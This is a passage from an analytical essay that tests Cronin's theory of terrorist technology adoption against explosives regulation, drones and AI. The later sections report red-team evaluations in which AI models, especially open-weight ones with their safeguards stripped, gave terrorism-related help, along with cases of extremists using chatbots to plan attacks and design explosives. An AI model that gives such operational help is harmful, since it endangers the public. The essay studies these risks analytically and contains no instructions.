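It did not end the campaign quickly. Irish republicans continued to bomb London for almost two years, and in January 1885 they attacked the Tower of London and the Houses of Parliament. The bombings stopped soon afterwards, but arrests and informers also played a part. Stiles reports that Cronin considers international cooperation between police and intelligence services essential to defeating the dynamite wave across Europe. It is therefore hard to say how much of the European decline came from restricting explosives.

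British prosecutors still use the 1883 Act, which now has to accommodate the hobbyists who are important to Cronin's theory. According to guidance from the CPS, the main prosecuting authority in England and Wales, the Supreme Court accepted in 2020 that personal experimentation or self-education can be a lawful purpose. The defendant must prove that purpose on the balance of probabilities.

Hammes's description of America as unregulated is too simple. In October 1917, six months after the country entered the First World War, Congress introduced a national licensing system for explosives (US Congress, 1917). Manufacturers, sellers and buyers needed licences, sellers had to record every transaction, and officials could refuse applicants they believed to be disloyal. The law applied only "when the United States is at war", and its immediate purpose was to prevent sabotage. Munroe (1921), in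 *Regulation of Explosives in the United States*, lists attacks on munitions plants, ships and bridges from before the country joined the war.

Van H. Manning, who ran the system as director of the Bureau of Mines, thought it worked. *Government Is Active in Safeguarding Explosives*, a newspaper account of his report, says that any criminal had previously been able to buy any quantity of explosives with few questions asked. It also reports that under the new rules one would-be bomber needed two months to make a device because he could no longer buy powder freely, and the authorities caught him before he used it. Manning also reported that miners' dangerous habit of taking explosives home had fallen by about 80 percent in Kansas and Alabama. He was judging his own programme, however, and one arrest cannot show how many attacks the rules prevented.

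Licensing clearly did not prevent every bombing. The United States remained formally at war until 1921, so the law, as written, still applied when anarchists bombed several American cities in June 1919 and when a bomb killed at least 30 people on Wall Street in September 1920. Enforcement may have slackened after the fighting stopped, which would make these attacks weaker evidence against licensing.

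Within three weeks of Pearl Harbor, the US Congress rewrote the earlier law in the *Federal Explosives Act* (1941) and removed "in time of war" from its title. According to the US Department of Justice's *Federal Explosives Statutes*, the criminal provisions of the modern federal law were a response to "bombing outrages" in the late 1960s.

Hammes asks whether regulation of this kind treats the symptoms of violence or its causes. Judging by his own figures, the violence seems to have had more than one cause. He counts an average of about three anarchist and unionist bombings a year nationally, but he also cites a 1908 newspaper report of one bombing a month in Chicago alone. If both figures are right, many of the Chicago bombers were probably ordinary criminals, and better labour relations would not have stopped them. Restricting supply can work against bombers with different motives. It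 can also have side effects, and Hammes believes that two decades of hardening America against terrorism helped produce the over-militarised police who confronted protesters in 2020.

The 1917 law also partly answers Avant's question about how to regulate without strangling. Mines could keep blasting because a licensed foreman could issue explosives to workers for a job, but the foreman had to make sure they returned what was left. This was practical because most legitimate users of dynamite worked under supervision for a business. Smartphones and small drones have far more legitimate users, most of them unsupervised, so this part of explosives law is the hardest to copy, even though it worked most neatly for dynamite.

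### Sharing the work of regulation

Avant proposes sharing governance more widely. She argues in the Law and colleagues roundtable that narrow interests can capture states, and that government action often works better when companies and civil society groups also commit to public goals. She points to groups that can criticise governments as readily as terrorists, such as the Global Network Initiative, in which companies, academics and civil society organisations work to limit repression and violence online, and Citizen Lab at the University of Toronto, which investigates the use of technology against human rights.

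Cronin replies that internet governance is a subject for a different book, since many of the technologies in hers do not depend on the web. She denies treating states as the only governors of technology, and mentions other bodies concerned with robotics and AI, including United Nations forums and the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots. The disagreement is partly about emphasis, but it matters for enforcement because a company can decline to join a voluntary initiative.

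Voluntary action had not been enough in the explosives trade. Munroe writes that the regular manufacturers recognised the danger early and took what steps they could, but Manning found that criminals could buy explosives almost at will before licensing began. For AI systems used in counterterrorism, the CSIS brief recommends audits by independent experts under government oversight, rather than reliance on companies' assurances alone. These audits would give outside experts the role Avant wants for them, backed by the state's authority.

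## Drones and artificial intelligence as tests of the theory

Most terrorism experts regard armed groups as conservative, preferring guns and bombs that already work, but Cronin expected this to change. In her July 2021 reply in the Law and colleagues roundtable, she predicted that terrorists would make more use of small drones, robotics, 3D printing, facial recognition and autonomous systems. According to Spindel's review, in her book Cronin expects armed groups to use autonomous and semi-autonomous systems but thinks they are unlikely to obtain or adopt "full artificial intelligence".

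Spindel does not define "full" AI, and whether the forecast has succeeded depends on the definition. If the term means machines that can run an attack on their own, the forecast has held so far on the public evidence. But the forecast began to fail in November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT to the public, if "full" AI means the most capable general-purpose AI of the day. Cronin's own criteria favour cheap products that anyone can buy, so they would have contradicted the forecast once companies started selling AI like that.

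### Drones

Drones seem to support the theory, but Cronin was partly describing what had already happened. The Islamic State was arming hobby drones in Iraq and Syria before the book came out, and in October 2016 one of them killed two Kurdish fighters near Mosul. Cronin acknowledges in her reply that the group's innovations with social media and armed quadcopters shaped the book. She also accepts Boyd Brown's reminder that the idea predated the group's drones. In 2011 Rezwan Ferdaus, a physics graduate from Massachusetts, plotted to attack the Pentagon with a remote-controlled aircraft, and the FBI arrested him. A fairer test of the theory is whether other groups followed the Islamic State.

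Several armed groups have adopted drones since the Islamic State used them in Mosul. In October 2025 its West African branch, ISWAP, used armed drones in coordinated attacks on army bases in north-eastern Nigeria. The Nigerian army said it repelled the attacks and killed more than 50 fighters. ISWAP operates some 4,000 kilometres from Mosul, so this is the kind of spread Cronin predicted. But Horowitz's theory predicts it too, because ISWAP belongs to the organisation that pioneered the tactic. Drone use by Jama'at Nusrat al-Islam wal-Muslimin (JNIM), al-Qaeda's affiliate in the Sahel, is better evidence for Cronin's theory because JNIM is a rival of the Islamic State.

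A hobby drone meets most of Cronin's criteria. It is cheap, portable, easy to fly and openly sold in shops, and it works in a cluster with smartphones and online video. It is easier to hide on the ground than in the air. Spindel's doubt about everyday products as symbols applies here too, but the Islamic State made drone footage a regular part of its propaganda. Broekaert and Clarke (2026), in *The Pandemonium Narrative and Its Limits*, recount that the researchers Yannick Veilleux-Lepage and Emil Archambault credit the group with this and three other innovations. It also dropped explosives from drones, used drones to observe during other attacks, and built the whole programme without a state sponsor.

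The last of these matters most for Cronin's argument, because states have helped other groups. Brown lists the 2019 attack on Saudi Arabia's Aramco oil facilities among the destabilising uses of open technology and attributes it to the Houthis, a Yemeni movement backed by Iran. The United States blamed Iran itself. An attack with that much state involvement is weak evidence of what a small group can do with a product bought in a shop.

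Skill still limited what the Islamic State could do. Broekaert and Clarke describe how its vehicle bombs improved through trial and error, then got worse towards the end of the battle for Mosul in 2017, mainly because so many of its engineers had died. The materials were not much more sophisticated or harder to understand than before, but the group had lost the engineers' tacit knowledge.

There is little evidence that terrorists have used autonomous weapons. Broekaert and Clarke find no clear evidence that the Islamic State has carried out AI-enabled attacks or used fully autonomous drones. The closest case is JNIM, whose recent progress leads analysts Niccola Milnes and Rida Lyammouri to infer that it may already be using open-source AI to modify its drones, but Broekaert and Clarke want more evidence. Analysts have also long expected terrorists to deliver explosives by self-driving car,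 but no terrorist has done so.

Broekaert and Clarke expect some techniques from the war in Ukraine to reach Islamic State branches in Somalia, the Sahel and Afghanistan. They add that the groups may decide simple drones are a better use of their money. That choice would fit Cronin's view that a terrorist's tools only have to be good enough, but count against her forecast about autonomous systems.

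### Artificial intelligence and the ten criteria

Broekaert and Clarke think Cronin's theory can help explain why terrorists choose particular technologies. Their example is the attack in New Orleans on New Year's Day 2025, in which a man inspired by the Islamic State drove a truck into a crowd and killed 14 people. He had scouted the area with smart glasses and rented the electric truck through a peer-to-peer service. These products fit Cronin's list, but they do not explain the death toll very well, since an attacker in Nice killed 86 people with an ordinary truck in 2016.

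AI needs a more careful comparison because companies supply it in two ways. A hosted model runs on computers that the developer or a cloud company controls, and users reach it through an app or website. With an open-weight model, users can download the trained parameters and run the model on their own hardware.

| Criterion | Hosted models | Open-weight models |
|---|---|---|
| Accessible | Open to most people with an internet connection, unless the developer bans them | Open to anyone who can download the files |
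| Cheap | Free or a modest subscription | Free to download, but users need hardware |
| Simple to use | Yes, in ordinary language | Harder to set up, but getting easier |
| Transportable | Works on a phone with a signal | Smaller models run offline on a laptop |
| Concealable | Looks like ordinary use, but the developer can see it | The developer sees nothing |
| Effective | Uncertain | Uncertain, and usually less capable |
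| Useful in many contexts | Yes | Yes |
| Part of a cluster | Works with phones and social media | Users can also build it into other software |
| Symbolically resonant | Weakly | Weakly |
| Open to unexpected uses | Yes, within the developer's limits | Yes, without those limits |

AI meets most of the criteria. "Effective" is the hardest to judge, because a chatbot does no damage itself. Its effect depends on whether its answers help someone do something they could not have done otherwise.

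AI's symbolism may even discourage some jihadists from using it. After the Islamic State killed more than 140 people at a Moscow concert hall in March 2024, a supporter circulated an AI-generated news bulletin about the attack. Broekaert and Clarke report that other supporters argued over whether they could use a technology trained on unbelievers' data. Later videos blurred the artificial newsreader's face, apparently to respect a religious prohibition on depicting living beings. In June 2025 a magazine of the group's Afghan branch called AI a personal religious duty, then retracted the claim, some researchers think because other jihadists ridiculed it.

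AI also creates a problem for Cronin's view that armed groups rarely work with the newest technology. A hosted service can let people use a developer's latest model from a phone for little or no money, so they do not have to wait for the technology to become old and cheap, as they did with earlier weapons.

### Makers who stay involved

Spindel cites DJI, whose drones sent location data back to the company, as an example of a maker that stays involved after the sale. She suggests in the Law and colleagues roundtable that armed groups may now have to consider where a product comes from. The US military stopped using those drones in 2017, and a terrorist group would have at least as much reason to worry. A maker can also give up some of its influence, as DJI did in January 2025 when it stopped blocking its drones from entering most restricted airspace in the United States and began showing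 pilots a warning instead.

The developer of a hosted AI model has much more control over its use than DJI has over its drones. The developer can read requests, refuse them, close accounts and report users to the police. How much this helps depends on what the developer does with the information. In April 2025 Austrian police arrested an 18-year-old whom they suspected of planning to attack the Israeli embassy and a Shia mosque in Vienna. According to Broekaert and Clarke, investigators found no imminent plot but did find ChatGPT logs full of violent fantasies and questions about explosives. OpenAI had flagged the attacker's conversations before the 2026 school shooting at Tumbler Ridge in Canada, but Broekaert and Clarke judge that it failed to act on them properly.

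The developer of an open-weight model has none of these powers over a downloaded copy. Users can remove the copy's safeguards, and nobody can recall it. In discussions among Islamic State supporters that Broekaert and Clarke observed up to April 2026, one user recommended local models because they do not pass questions to companies that might report the user.

Tests by Tech Against Terrorism, a British non-profit that counters terrorist activity online, show how much altering a model matters. In the first round, published in July, the organisation put almost 2,500 requests to 27 models, according to its *AI Terrorism Blind Spot* (2026). The models refused 57 percent of the requests. About a third of the answers gave a would-be attacker usable help beyond what a web search would easily find; DW gives the figure as 32 percent. Two open-weight models without their safeguards complied with 89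 and 100 percent of requests.

Those two models explain only part of the overall result. If every model received the same number of requests, they could account for at most seven of the 32 percentage points, and the other 25 models would have averaged at least 27 percent. Unaltered open-weight models were also not consistently worse than hosted ones. Tech Against Terrorism ranked a hosted model, Anthropic's Claude, and an open-weight model, Falcon3, as the safest.

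The second round, in October, covered more than 130 models, and three in five failed. CBS News' *Researchers asked AI models to help with terrorist operations* (2026) defines failure as a score below 90 out of 100 or a single complete and specific answer on a mass-casualty subject. That is a reasonable standard for a safety test, but the failure rate does not mean that three in five answers were dangerous. A model with a 1 in 200 chance of giving such an answer to each mass-casualty request would have about a 78 percent chance of failing a test with 300 independent requests.

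Altering the models again made the largest difference. Kitson (2026), in *Almost two-thirds of AI systems fail terrorism-related safety tests*, reports that every altered model failed. One version of Meta's Llama 3.1 scored 97 before alteration and about three afterwards. Tech Against Terrorism also counted more than 29,000 online repositories offering models without safeguards, though the count does not show how many people use them or for what.

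An open-weight AI model is fully open by Cronin's definition because people can use it, pass it on and find new purposes for it. A hosted model is only partly open because users can buy access and find new purposes within limits but cannot pass on the model.

A commercial model that its developer keeps for internal use allows the public none of these things, so it is closed by Cronin's definition even though it is commercially funded. It can become more open if the company sells access, if someone steals it, or if a competitor publishes an equally good model. The company cannot control the last of these, so keeping a model internal may only delay public access to its abilities.

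### Propaganda

Supporters of armed groups first used AI for propaganda. According to Broekaert and Clarke, Islamic State supporters began experimenting with it in about 2023, making images at first and later songs, news bulletins and translations. Supporters usually tried a tool before the group endorsed it. The group's official media also appear to have used AI for images and translation.

Broekaert and Clarke find little evidence that this has increased the group's audience, recruitment or violence. One reason may be that everyone else can produce more material too, so the group's output faces more competition for attention. They still think small gains could matter, since a few extra recruits can be enough for an attack. They also expect the group to try "microtargeting", using personal data to tailor messages to very small audiences. Cronin's theory suggests that accessible technology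 will help groups mobilise. AI has clearly made propaganda easier to produce, but nobody has yet shown that it mobilises more people.

### Help with planning

The evidence on planning is stronger, and much of it comes from Nigeria. *Terrorists Aren't Waiting for AI Safety to Catch Up* (Juelich 2026) draws on interviews that Antonia Juelich, a Cambridge researcher, conducted in summer 2025 and early 2026. Former members of Boko Haram, the jihadist movement from which ISWAP split, told her that they had begun using AI years earlier. ADF Magazine reports that she interviewed 27 former members of the two groups, including mid-level commanders and technical specialists, who said they had used AI to plan attacks, fix weapons and design explosive devices. When trenches around military bases held up their attacks, commanders asked AI how to cross them. "God has helped us, and so will AI," one former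 commander said, according to HSToday's *ISIS-Backed Terror Group Using Major AI Tools to Plan Attacks*.

These interviews are much more direct evidence about operations than chatroom messages are. They also suggest that poor infrastructure does not entirely prevent armed groups from using AI. Only about 13 percent of people in Chad were online in 2025, yet groups fighting around Lake Chad found ways to use AI. But the interviewees were relying on memory and were last involved in 2024, so their accounts cannot show what AI contributed to the drone attacks of October 2025 or how those attacks would have gone without it. In his editor's note to Juelich's article, Daniel Byman writes that Boko Haram used AI to "make itself more deadly", which is more than this evidence supports.

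Other evidence confirms that hosted models can help people plan attacks. Juelich reports that in November 2026 the US Government Accountability Office, which investigates for Congress, obtained viable attack plans from ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok. Tech Against Terrorism has documented more than 30 public cases in which people got operational help from AI for terrorism, violent extremism or mass violence. The cases involve at least 11 AI tools and are linked to more than 70 deaths.

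Kitson writes that the October research found no evidence of extremist organisations using "the tools", apart from one extremist chatbot. "The tools" probably refers to models without safeguards, the subject of that part of the article, because a claim about all AI would contradict both Juelich and Tech Against Terrorism's own count. If so, the models that developers control least are not yet the ones that armed groups are known to use most. Ordinary chatbots may have been good enough and easier to use. The use of a model that runs offline is also harder to detect, so the comparison probably understates how many people use one.

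### Added lethality

Help from a chatbot in planning an attack does not necessarily make the attack deadlier. A person may ask for information that they could have found elsewhere, or follow the chatbot's advice and fail. Tech Against Terrorism counts 70 deaths in cases where AI played some part, but the attackers might have killed as many people without it.

CSIS expects terrorists to rely on commercial and open-source tools, with "cumulative rather than revolutionary" results. Broekaert and Clarke similarly think AI makes the worst scenarios more severe but only moderately worsens the likelier ones, such as propaganda and planning. Past warnings are a reason for some caution. In 2009 President Barack Obama warned that al-Qaeda wanted to launch cyberattacks, but researchers have not confidently attributed a destructive one to any terrorist organisation. Broekaert and Clarke are nevertheless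 almost certain that more attackers will ask chatbots for personalised advice. They also point out that the small number of known plots partly reflects how little governments disclose.

An experiment can come closer to measuring what AI adds because it includes people who do the same task without it. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 153 novices to work in a real laboratory with either AI models and the internet or the internet alone. About 5 percent of the AI group and about 7 percent of the other group completed the core set of tasks, but the difference was not statistically significant. The AI group did better on four of the five individual tasks, though none of these differences was significant either. The researchers estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible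 range from 0.74 to 2.62.

The result supports Jackson and Kenney's argument that instructions are a poor substitute for practice. But the trial could have missed a useful benefit, because only about nine people finished the core tasks and the estimated range runs from a moderate loss to a large gain. The trial ran from June to August 2025, and developers have released much stronger models since. It also tested beginners on difficult biology, whereas Juelich's interviewees included experienced fighters who wanted help with weapons they already used. Such fighters could get explicit knowledge from AI and practice from their group.
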